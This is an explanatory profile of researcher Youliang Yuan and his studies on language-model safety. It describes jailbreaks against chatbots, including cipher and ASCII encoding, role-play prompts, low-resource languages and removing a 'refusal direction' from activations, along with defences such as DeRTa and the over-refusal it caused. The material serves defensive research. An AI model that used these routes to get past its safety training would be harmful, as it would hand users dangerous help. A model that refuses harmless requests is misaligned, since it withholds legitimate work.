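# Youliang Yuan and his research on the safety of language models

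## Who is Youliang Yuan, and with whom has he worked?

Youliang Yuan is a computer scientist who studies the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has published mainly from The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen), where he began a doctorate, and did part of that work as an intern at Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs WeChat. He is first author of three papers on the subject. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered many harmful questions in cipher that it refused to answer in plain language (*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*). Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) then trained models to break off a harmful answer partway through (*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*). Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models warn people of everyday dangers without being asked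 (*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*).

### Education and posts

Yuan's home page listed, as of November 2025, a bachelor's degree from the School of Physics Science and Engineering at Tongji University and a master's from the School of Computer Science at Wuhan University, both without dates. He then began a doctorate in the School of Data Science at CUHK-Shenzhen, with Pinjia He as his adviser. He already gave that school as his affiliation in the cipher study, which first appeared in August 2023.

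Yuan did two industry internships during his doctorate. At Tencent AI Lab, he worked on the safety of language models under Zhaopeng Tu. In November 2025 he was a research intern at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company whose app is also called RedNote. There, with Wenxiang Jiao as his mentor, Yuan studied what he calls the proactivity of language models, which is their ability to offer help before a user asks for it.

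It is unclear whether he has since finished the doctorate. The latest dated evidence is from June 2026, when *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) listed him at CUHK-Shenzhen and as joint corresponding author with He. That affiliation could belong to a student, a recent graduate or a member of staff.

On his home page, Yuan briefly describes his focus as the reliability of AI systems, especially language models. His main interest is the alignment of models and agents, which means getting their behaviour to match what people intend, including when a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. He wants his research to be "interesting, insightful, and impactful". The biography mentions no talk, interview or essay, and as of June 2026 he had left the interests field empty on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. There is therefore little evidence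 of his personal opinions about the risks of AI. The 2025 paper contains an argument that a safety assistant should act without waiting for a question, but it has eight authors and should not be read as a statement of his personal beliefs.

### Collaborators

Wenxuan Wang, Jen-tse Huang, Jiao and He co-wrote all three papers that Yuan led. Tu also co-wrote the first two.

Pinjia He is a software engineering researcher. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, lists him as assistant professor and assistant dean for research, with a doctorate from The Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2018 and three postdoctoral years at ETH Zurich. Much of his earlier work was on system logs, the records a program produces as it runs. In 2020 and 2021 he also worked on testing machine translation. Testers rarely have a correct translation to compare against, so He and his co-authors changed the input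 sentence in a controlled way and looked for changes in the output that should not have occurred. In the cipher study, which has a somewhat similar design, the experimenters change the written form of a harmful question but not its meaning, and check whether the model still declines.

Tu also has a background in translation. During the joint work, he was a principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab, where he worked on machine translation and language models. By May 2026 he had become head of digital human algorithms in the multimodal department of Tencent Hunyuan, the company's AI model division, where his team builds companion agents.

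Jiao worked at both companies where Yuan was an intern. He received his doctorate from The Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2021, was a senior researcher at Tencent AI Lab until 2025, and then moved to Xiaohongshu, where he still worked in June 2026. Yuan's second internship was therefore with someone who had been his co-author since 2023. Wang and Huang were interns at Tencent at the same time as Yuan and gave their university as The Chinese University of Hong Kong, which the papers list separately from the one in Shenzhen. In the 2025 paper, Wang was affiliated with Renmin University of China and Huang with Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

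The affiliation notes suggest how the university and the company shared the early work, though they don't show who had which idea. Six of the cipher study's seven authors, all except He, gave Tencent AI Lab as an affiliation. According to a footnote in both that study and the 2024 paper, Yuan, Wang and Huang did the work while interning at the lab. The corresponding author on both papers, who formally answers for them after publication, was He, the academic adviser.

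By 2025 the balance of affiliations had shifted. The study of everyday dangers listed no authors from Tencent and five of its eight from CUHK-Shenzhen, including three new collaborators of Yuan's: Yuejin Xie, Chihao Shen and Menghan Tian. Xie later shared first authorship of *PaSBench-Video* with Yusong Zhao, who by then had an affiliation at Tsinghua University. Yuan was third author and a joint corresponding author on that paper, which suggests that he had begun to help direct other people's projects.

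### Papers

Author order is the best public evidence of who did what, but it is rough. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last is usually senior, while the positions in between are hard to interpret. By that convention, Yuan led three of the seven papers below and contributed to the other four. The venues are ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, and ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, whose *Findings* volume publishes papers accepted outside the main programme.

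| Paper | Year and venue | Yuan's place |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* | ICLR 2024; first version August 2023 | 1st of 7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* | Preprint, July 2024 | 1st of 8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* | NeurIPS 2025 | 1st of 8 |
| Wang and colleagues, *The Earth is Flat?* | Preprint, 2024 | 4th of 7 |
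| Huang and colleagues, *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* | ICLR 2024 | 6th of 9 |
| Wang and colleagues, *All Languages Matter* | *Findings* of ACL 2024 | 4th of 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, *PaSBench-Video* | Preprint, June 2026 | 3rd of 7, joint corresponding author |

*The Earth is Flat?* is about finding factual errors in what language models write. *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* applies psychological questionnaires to chatbots; Tu notes that ICLR gave it an oral presentation, which only 1.2% of papers received. *All Languages Matter* examines whether models are as safe in other languages as in English, so it is closely related to the cipher study. *PaSBench-Video* extends the 2025 work on everyday dangers from still images and written logs to video.

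### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. A model with only this training will continue a request for burglary advice as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Part of this later training, called safety training, teaches it to decline harmful requests.

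In its simplest form the developer collects pairs, each made up of a harmful question *q* and a safe answer *r*, and adjusts the model until the safe answer becomes likely. Yuan and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as an average over all such pairs. For one pair it is:

loss = −[log P(r₁ | q) + log P(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the safe answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to 0, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The loss is therefore small when the model was already likely to write the safe answer, and large when it was likely to write something else. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss.

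Developers combine this with other measures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Developers also filter harmful text out of the original training data and employ "red teams" to attack a model before its release. Yuan and colleagues point out in the cipher study that OpenAI spent six months on work of this kind before it released GPT-4.

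A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, usually opening with a stock phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". A model can also learn to decline harmless requests that merely look dangerous, a fault known as over-refusal. A model that declined everything would be safe by most measures but useless, so the 2024 paper also includes scores for mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions.

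A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks translate the request into another form, such as a cipher, computer code or a language with little training data. Others place it in a fictional scenario, spread it over several turns of conversation, or add a string of characters found by computer search. The last kind is normally a "white-box" attack, meaning that it requires access to the model's internals. A "black-box" attack requires only the ability to send messages.

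Both papers cite an analysis by Wei and colleagues, who proposed two reasons that jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, in which training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being safe, and a prompt makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has learned a skill from its original training text that its safety training didn't cover. Yuan and colleagues classify their ciphers as the second kind.

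The cipher study measures how often safety training fails by the unsafe-response rate, the share of all replies that are harmful. The researchers drew 199 questions from each of 11 subject areas, such as crime and insults, and had GPT-4, which was also one of the models tested, judge every reply using instructions written for that area. Human checks in the crime area found that GPT-4's judgments were 96.3% accurate on average, which is good enough to detect large gaps between ciphers, but differences of two or three points mean little.

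The unsafe-response rate includes garbled replies in its denominator. Suppose a model gives 200 replies, of which 100 are harmful, 60 are refusals and 40 are gibberish because the model handles the cipher badly. The unsafe-response rate is 50%, although 62.5% of the readable replies are harmful. A low rate can therefore mean that the model handled the cipher badly, not that its safety training worked. To avoid the worst cases, the paper reports no rate for ciphers that hardly ever produced a valid reply.

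The 2024 paper uses the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a particular jailbreak. Each attack has its own rate, so a model's average depends on which attacks the experimenters chose. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed set of 200 harmful questions, 100 from each of two public collections, and judged the replies by hand. They used only 50 questions for two attacks that need a lot of computing, so a single reply changes those rates by two percentage points, compared with half a point for the other attacks.

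The two rates are the same kind of fraction, but they aren't comparable because the papers use different questions and judges. Both papers set the models to pick the most probable next token at each step, which yields essentially one fixed reply per prompt. The rates therefore don't measure what an attacker could achieve by generating several different replies to the same prompt and keeping the worst.

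## Does safety training carry over to ciphers and other languages?

In 2023 Yuan and his co-authors tested whether language models still refuse harmful requests that are not in ordinary English. The study he led used ciphers, and another that he co-wrote compared English with nine other languages. In both, safety training carried over only partly. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the 2023 rates are not a guide to current chatbots. Later studies show that the gap between languages persists, mainly in languages with little training data.

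### The cipher study

Yuan and colleagues encoded the requests in true ciphers or in standard computer codes such as ASCII, which assigns a number to each letter.

The questions came from a Chinese safety benchmark. The researchers left out those tied to China and translated the questions they selected into English, so they could run the same test in both languages. They used the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT.

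Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 gave a harmful reply to the crime questions in ordinary language. When the researchers used ASCII in English, 23.7% of GPT-3.5's replies and 72.1% of GPT-4's were harmful, averaged over all 11 areas. The corresponding rates for the best Chinese encoding were 17.4% and 45.2%.

The rates came close to 100% for insults, unfairness and mental health, but some of the benchmark's questions don't ask for anything dangerous. One asks whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight, and another is a statement by someone who has lost all motivation and hope. A harmful reply to these is cruel or discouraging, which is a serious failure when the person is distressed, but is different from helping with a crime. GPT-4, which judged the replies, was 96.3% accurate on average but as low as 79.2% on GPT-3.5's replies in ASCII, and the researchers did not check its accuracy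 outside the crime area.

Yuan and his co-authors attribute the results to mismatched generalisation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe in *Jailbroken*. By this explanation, GPT-4 had learned to read the encodings, but its safety training had not taught it to refuse requests written in them.

Wei and colleagues had already seen this with 32 harmful requests in another standard encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while 91% of GPT-3.5's replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the text. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because safety training would have to cover every new ability. They proposed a standard of "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

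Two further results from the cipher study fit this explanation. GPT-4 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-3.5 and was also much better at using ASCII, succeeding 98% of the time on 100 harmless instructions, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. Letter-substitution ciphers that the researchers invented didn't work, which suggests that the models learned to use existing ciphers from their original training text.

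### Was GPT-4 too smart to be safe?

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that GPT-4 was unsafe because it was so capable. The study's data on Claude 2, Anthropic's model from mid-2023, count against a simple version of this. Claude 2 gave valid (natural and relevant) replies to 96% of the crime questions in ASCII, and none were harmful, so understanding a code does not by itself make a model unsafe. The sample seems to have been only 50 questions, so Claude 2's true rate of harmful replies could be a few per cent, but GPT-4's rate on these questions was 68.3%. An older Anthropic model, Claude 1.3, was less resistant in the earlier test by Wei and colleagues, where it answered 38% of the encoded requests.

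The instructions given with the questions, as well as the encoding, evidently caused much of the harmful output. In one condition, the questions and replies stayed in ordinary English or Chinese, and only the instructions around them changed. GPT-4 still gave harmful replies to 70.9% of the English crime questions. When the researchers removed either of two parts of those instructions, the rate fell to 3% or less. Removing one of the same parts from the ASCII condition cut GPT-4's rate from 68.3% to 6.5%.

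Yuan and colleagues suggest that the condition without encoding works because models have a "secret cipher" of their own. Their results can be explained more simply by a conflict between following instructions and refusing, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

Garbled replies lower the unsafe-response rate, so the comparison with GPT-3.5 also needs a correction for them. The estimates in this table divide that rate by the share of valid replies, which the study reports for samples of 50. They are rough and assume that the judge never marked a garbled reply as harmful.

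| Condition (crime questions) | GPT-3.5, all replies | GPT-3.5, valid replies | GPT-4, all replies | GPT-4, valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, English | 37.2% | about 78% | 68.3% | about 68% |
| UTF, Chinese | 39.2% | about 75% | 46.2% | about 47% |
| Unicode, Chinese | 26.6% | about 37% | 10.7% | about 11% |
| No encoding, English | 38.2% | about 38% | 70.9% | about 74% |
| No encoding, Chinese | 35.7% | about 36% | 53.3% | about 53% |

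When GPT-3.5 could reply sensibly to real encodings, it was about as likely as GPT-4 to give a harmful reply, or more likely. It seemed safe in ASCII mostly because it couldn't reply sensibly. GPT-4 was clearly more likely to give harmful replies only in the condition without encoding, where both models understood nearly everything. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: GPT-4's abilities exposed it to requests that GPT-3.5 couldn't process, and it also complied more readily with the surrounding instructions.

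Yuan and his co-authors repeated the condition without encoding for *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, and the order of the two models reversed, with GPT-4 giving harmful replies to 6.5% of requests and GPT-3.5 to 81.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones because the 2024 paper used different questions and newer models (a GPT-4 Turbo version from April 2024 and a GPT-3.5 version from January 2024). It also used human judges, who counted a reply as harmful only if it gave specific information that someone could use.

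Still, the new questions and stricter judging can't easily explain why one model's rate fell so far while the other's rose. The experiment could not show why GPT-4's rate fell, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had made the model more resistant to this attack, which had been public for about eight months. Any such protection was far from general, since the same version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 82.5% of requests disguised as a programming task.

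### Ten languages

Far more people write to chatbots in Hindi or Arabic than in ASCII, and many of them have no intention of evading safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark that tests whether such users get the same protection as English speakers. It covers ten languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. In each language there are 200 questions in each of 14 categories, for a total of 28,000. Seven categories cover ordinary kinds of harm, such as crime and insults, six cover kinds of manipulative instruction, and one covers common sense about physical safety. The questions were machine-translated, and professional translators corrected them in two rounds.

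The researchers tested ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and Vicuna, an open model built on the first Llama. Every model gave unsafe replies more often in each of the other languages than in English.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Japanese, 29.9% |
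| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% (without Arabic and Bengali) | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

ChatGPT was generally unsafe most often in the languages with the least training text. Bengali made up less than 0.01% of the training text of GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, while English made up almost 93%. But the relationship is loose, because GPT-3's training text contained far more French than Chinese, yet ChatGPT was unsafe more often in French (13.7%) than in Chinese (8.1%).

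The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because ChatGPT judged the replies after machine translation into English, and human checks put its accuracy at 88.5%. In a larger check of eight languages and five categories, people judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's own English replies unsafe, and an average of about 8.5% in the other seven languages. The automatic judgments somewhat overstated the gap for ChatGPT, with figures of 2.0% and about 10.4%.

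Part of the gap also has little to do with refusal. ChatGPT did worst on the common-sense category, a set of multiple-choice questions about physical safety. A model can get these wrong because it lacks the knowledge or misreads the language. Weak comprehension therefore made ChatGPT look less safe on these questions, although it made GPT-3.5 look safer in the cipher study.

To reduce unsafe replies, Wang and colleagues also tried telling ChatGPT to think in English and then reply in the user's language. Across Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French, the average unsafe rate fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, with a much larger drop in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) than in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). They tested only three categories and left out Bengali and Hindi, two of the languages where ChatGPT did worst, and they acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem. Its partial success suggests that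 ChatGPT already had a safeguard that requests in other languages often failed to trigger.

*Soteria* (2025) later used XSafety to test a method that adjusts selected parts of a model for each language, and unsafe replies fell in all the models tested.

### The gap in later models

By 2025 small open models refused reliably in many widely spoken languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by a separate group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested three of them on 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Google's Gemma 2 complied with 0.4% of the requests in English and fewer than 8% in every other language except Yoruba, where it complied with 56.6%. Meta's Llama 3.1 varied more across languages, complying with 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

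Similar failures occur in languages other than Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped 23 languages by how much web text exists in each. Three small open models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the group with the most text and 43.9% in the group with the least. In the group with the least text, the models still answered most harmless requests, refusing only 9.8%.

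Evidence on newer and larger models is more mixed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, which directly answered 1.7% to 24.5% of harmful requests depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 22 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused about as often in Chinese as they did on average across eight languages. The gap seems to depend on the language and the kind of request as well as on the model.

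Poor comprehension can still make a model look safer than it is. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a small Qwen model refused adversarial requests 41.1 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English. Even the replies that weren't refusals were less harmful outside English. The researchers concluded that models were worse at following long role-play scenarios, not safer. GPT-3.5's results with ciphers have much the same explanation.

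### Why refusal fails to carry over

Researchers can now look for the cause inside open models. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

When the researchers removed this direction from the model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing. Removing a direction calculated from English requests also stopped refusals in the other languages, as did removing one calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests. Refusal in these languages therefore seems to rely on one shared mechanism. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to the model separating harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, which gives the shared mechanism a weak signal.

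Ivanova found a limit to this universality. Adding the English direction to the activations cut compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but compliance remained at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and at 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik.

Aziz and colleagues disagree that the models fail to detect harm. They calculated a direction from ten languages with plentiful data and used it to score requests in other languages. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one at least 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But the scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests reached the range where the model normally refuses. Strengthening the signal along that direction restored many refusals.

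*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result. It compares the English refusal direction with the equivalent directions in Amharic, Twi and Swahili and finds that their similarity is mostly near zero or negative. The two results are partly compatible, since even a slight overlap with the English direction can be enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but this doesn't explain the negative similarities. The studies used different models, layers and languages, so it is still unclear how often the information about harmfulness is missing and how often it is present but doesn't lead to a refusal.

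There is less dispute that safety training weakens in low-resource languages. A 2026 review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describes this as a recurring finding. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training on high-resource languages alone did consistently worse than training that also included other languages, across two models and two benchmarks.

The later change most relevant to ciphers is in how developers train models to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching its reasoning models the text of safety rules and training them to consider those rules before answering. In principle, such a model can decode a request and then check the decoded text against the rules, so developers would not need safety examples in every code. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, points out that OpenAI illustrated the method with an encoded request for illicit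 information. A single example cannot show how reliably the method works.

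## Can a model be trained to refuse partway through an answer?

Models can largely be trained to do this. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and his co-authors trained open models to break off harmful answers partway through, and jailbreaks then succeeded much less often. The training also made the models refuse many harmless requests, until the researchers added a small set of corrective examples. They revised the paper in May 2025, and it appeared that July in the main proceedings of ACL 2025.

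### Refusal position bias

In the data that developers use for safety training, safe answers almost always open with the refusal, and models trained on them refuse in the same place. Of 480 refusals by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, 478 came within the first five tokens. Yuan and colleagues call this refusal position bias, and their study starts from it.

The bias matters because a model chooses each token from the text so far. In standard safety training, "Sorry" only ever comes right after the question, never partway through a harmful answer, so this training doesn't make "Sorry" likely at that point. The model's original training on ordinary text also makes it likely to continue whatever has begun. Once a jailbreak gets the model past the first few words, little stops it from completing the answer.

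Yuan and colleagues add that a model that refuses only at the start must decide from the question alone, which may not contain enough information. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues later found some support for this in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). In a Llama 3.1 model, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt. They became easier to tell apart as the answer went on, but only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activations there.

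### How DeRTa works

Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa, needs three texts for each training example: a harmful question *q*, a safe answer *r* and a harmful answer *h*, which is *m* tokens long. For one example, the loss is:

loss = −log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − [log P(sorry | q) + log P(sorry | q, h₁) + … + log P(sorry | q, h₁, …, hₘ₋₁)]

As in the loss for standard safety training, P is the probability of the text before the bar, given the text after it.

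The part before the square brackets places the safe answer after the first *k* tokens of the harmful one, where *k* is a random number from 0 to *m*. This is ordinary safety training when *k* is 0, but if *k* is 30, the model has to produce a complete refusal after 30 tokens of harmful text. The model therefore practices switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, but only at one point in each example.

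The part in square brackets, which the researchers call Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO), covers all the other points. It raises the probability that the next token is "sorry" at each position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 places to learn to stop.

Suppose the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at four successive positions. With natural logarithms, the bracketed part contributes 0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30, or about 4.71. The last two positions account for 83% of that, so the training signal is strongest where the model is least likely to stop.

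The harmful tokens appear only after the bar, as context. If the model were also trained to predict them, it would learn to write the harmful answer as well as to abandon it.

The researchers took 3,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public collection. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and a version of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that they had trained to misbehave wrote the harmful ones. They mixed these with 60,000 ordinary examples to keep the models helpful. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models standard safety training with 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, twice the number of DeRTa examples, because each DeRTa example contains two answers.

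### Results against six attacks

The researchers trained LLaMA3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and two Mistral models, mostly starting from versions without instruction training. The six attacks were CodeAttack, PAIR, JailbreakChat, SelfCipher (the unencoded condition from the cipher study), CompletingAttack and AutoDAN. This table gives the attack success rates for the larger models and the averages calculated from them.

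| Attack | LLaMA3-70B: standard → DeRTa | LLaMA3-70B-Instruct: standard → DeRTa | Mistral 8×7B: standard → DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% → 21.5% | 80.5% → 5.5% | 67.0% → 32.0% |
| PAIR | 76.0% → 24.0% | 36.0% → 2.0% | 84.0% → 34.0% |
| JailbreakChat | 41.0% → 1.5% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 42.5% → 2.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 0.5% |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% → 4.0% | 90.0% → 5.5% | 94.5% → 4.5% |
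| AutoDAN | 74.0% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 84.0% → 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% → 8.8% | 34.9% → 2.2% | 77.1% → 12.6% |

For Mistral, the paper's text gives a larger improvement than its table, from 79.1% to 8.7%. Those figures match the average of only five attacks, without CodeAttack, so the table's averages are better to use.

The researchers devised CompletingAttack themselves, and standard training did very badly against it. Without that attack, LLaMA3-70B's average attack success rate would still fall from 65.7% to 9.8%. The method was weakest against CodeAttack and PAIR, which still succeeded between a fifth and a third of the time on the two models that started without instruction training.

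In one example of the intended behaviour, the DeRTa model was asked for help opening a fake bank account and told to answer a second time as a character with no rules. Speaking as the character, it first agreed to help, then apologised and refused in the next sentence. It had revealed nothing useful by then, but a model that stops later may already have given away part of the answer.

LLaMA3-70B's average score for mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions barely changed, falling from 81.9 to 81.4. The instruction-tuned version's average fell more, from 89.3 to 87.0.

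Most of the protection came from RTO. On LLaMA3-70B, adding only the harmful openings cut the average attack success rate from 70.6% to 47.3%, while RTO alone cut it to 14.6%. Using both cut it to 8.8%.

DeRTa trains on harmful answers, which standard safety training lacks. To test whether this alone explained its results, Yuan and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses harmful answers. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The abstract of *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* in the ACL proceedings reports that DeRTa defended against attacks better than the baseline methods. A likely reason is that DPO scores each answer as a whole, so a model can make a harmful answer improbable by avoiding its opening words.

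The 2024 abstract also claimed that DeRTa surpassed GPT-4, but the ACL abstract does not. The four attacks that the researchers ran against both models had an average success rate of 33.3% against GPT-4 and 11.8% against LLaMA3-70B with DeRTa. These averages don't measure how often each model would refuse harmless requests.

### A few tokens deep

A month before the DeRTa preprint, a group at Princeton University and Google DeepMind had published much the same diagnosis. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called the problem shallow safety alignment. Yuan's group had looked at where refusals occur. Qi's group measured how much safety training had changed the model at each position in an answer, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

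divergence = Σ P_trained(x) × log [P_trained(x) / P_base(x)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *x*. P_trained is the probability from the safety-trained model, and P_base is the probability from the same model before that training. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows the more they differ. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

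In another experiment, the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe even if its training changes little more than the first few words of its replies.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training takes this shortcut. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the model's own replies, and once these start with a refusal, hardly any harmful beginnings are left to penalise.

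Their remedy was similar to the first part of DeRTa. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and in about half the cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they gave the model the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the training reduced the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. It fell less against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

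These results look better than the DeRTa study's results for harmful openings alone, but the tests were very different. Qi's group started with a chat model that already had safety training, and the attack that supplies an opening closely resembles the new training examples. Yuan's group mostly started with raw models and used attacks that disguise the request.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's output probabilities changed most for the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues limited how much those probabilities could change for the first five tokens, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time after a full run of this training, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

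### Is greater depth enough?

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain mathematically why safety alignment is shallow. Even a base model is good at continuing a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later words changes the model little. For a target token with probability *p*, the loss pushes on that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. The push is 0.9 for an opening "Sorry" with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, both standard training and DPO therefore leave the later positions almost unchanged.

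Their proof assumes that the later probabilities come close to 1, but in the models they measured, the probabilities were nearer 0.5. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallowness to weaker training signals at later positions, but emphasises that early tokens influence everything after them.

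In DeRTa, RTO counters this effect by training the model to output "Sorry" in the middle of a harmful answer. The model gives that word a low probability there, so the training signal stays strong.

According to Zhang and colleagues, training a model on longer harmful openings makes it fail later in an answer but doesn't stop it from failing. They gave a Gemma 2 model trained by Qi's method 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of questions, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time.

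Lyu and colleagues object to treating depth as a goal in itself. They found that a reply can begin as a refusal and still turn harmful if an attacker inserts harmful text later. Such attacks succeeded 18.4% to 34.3% of the time against a Llama 2 model trained by Qi's method, depending on the length of the inserted text. Training the model to recover from the most dangerous insertions lowered the success rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%. The comparison did not include DeRTa, which trains a model to stop at any point in a harmful answer but not after a refusal that has turned harmful, so its protection in that case is uncertain.

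Other researchers have found different ways to make safety training reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies DPO in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the paper's measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. How far DPO's effect reaches therefore depends partly on how developers organise the training. *SAVeR²* (2026) teaches models to reason about safety and reports large changes throughout their answers to safety questions, but little change in their answers to general ones.

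Zhang and colleagues instead leave the model's weights unchanged. They pause the model at intervals during an answer and insert the marker that normally opens its turn. Many models then refuse, and a simple classifier applied to the activations at the marker blocked nearly all harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens. These models evidently contained the information needed to stop, even though they kept writing. This fits Yuan's view that standard training gives models no way to refuse late, and suggests that they can be given one without retraining.

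*ShallowDefend* (2026) disputes that safety training needs to act throughout an answer. It has the model assess the user's intent and state a decision before answering, and that decision then controls the rest of the reply. The paper still considers a stock opening phrase too fragile, so the disagreement is mainly about where to fix shallow refusals.

### The cost in over-refusal

DeRTa's clearest drawback was over-refusal, which rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. This barely showed in the helpfulness scores, probably because the mathematics problems and everyday instructions used to measure helpfulness seldom look dangerous. When the researchers added 200 borderline examples to the training data, over-refusal fell to 18.0%, with an attack success rate of 13.2%. The main results come from training without these examples, so they overstate how safe DeRTa makes a model that still answers harmless requests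 normally.

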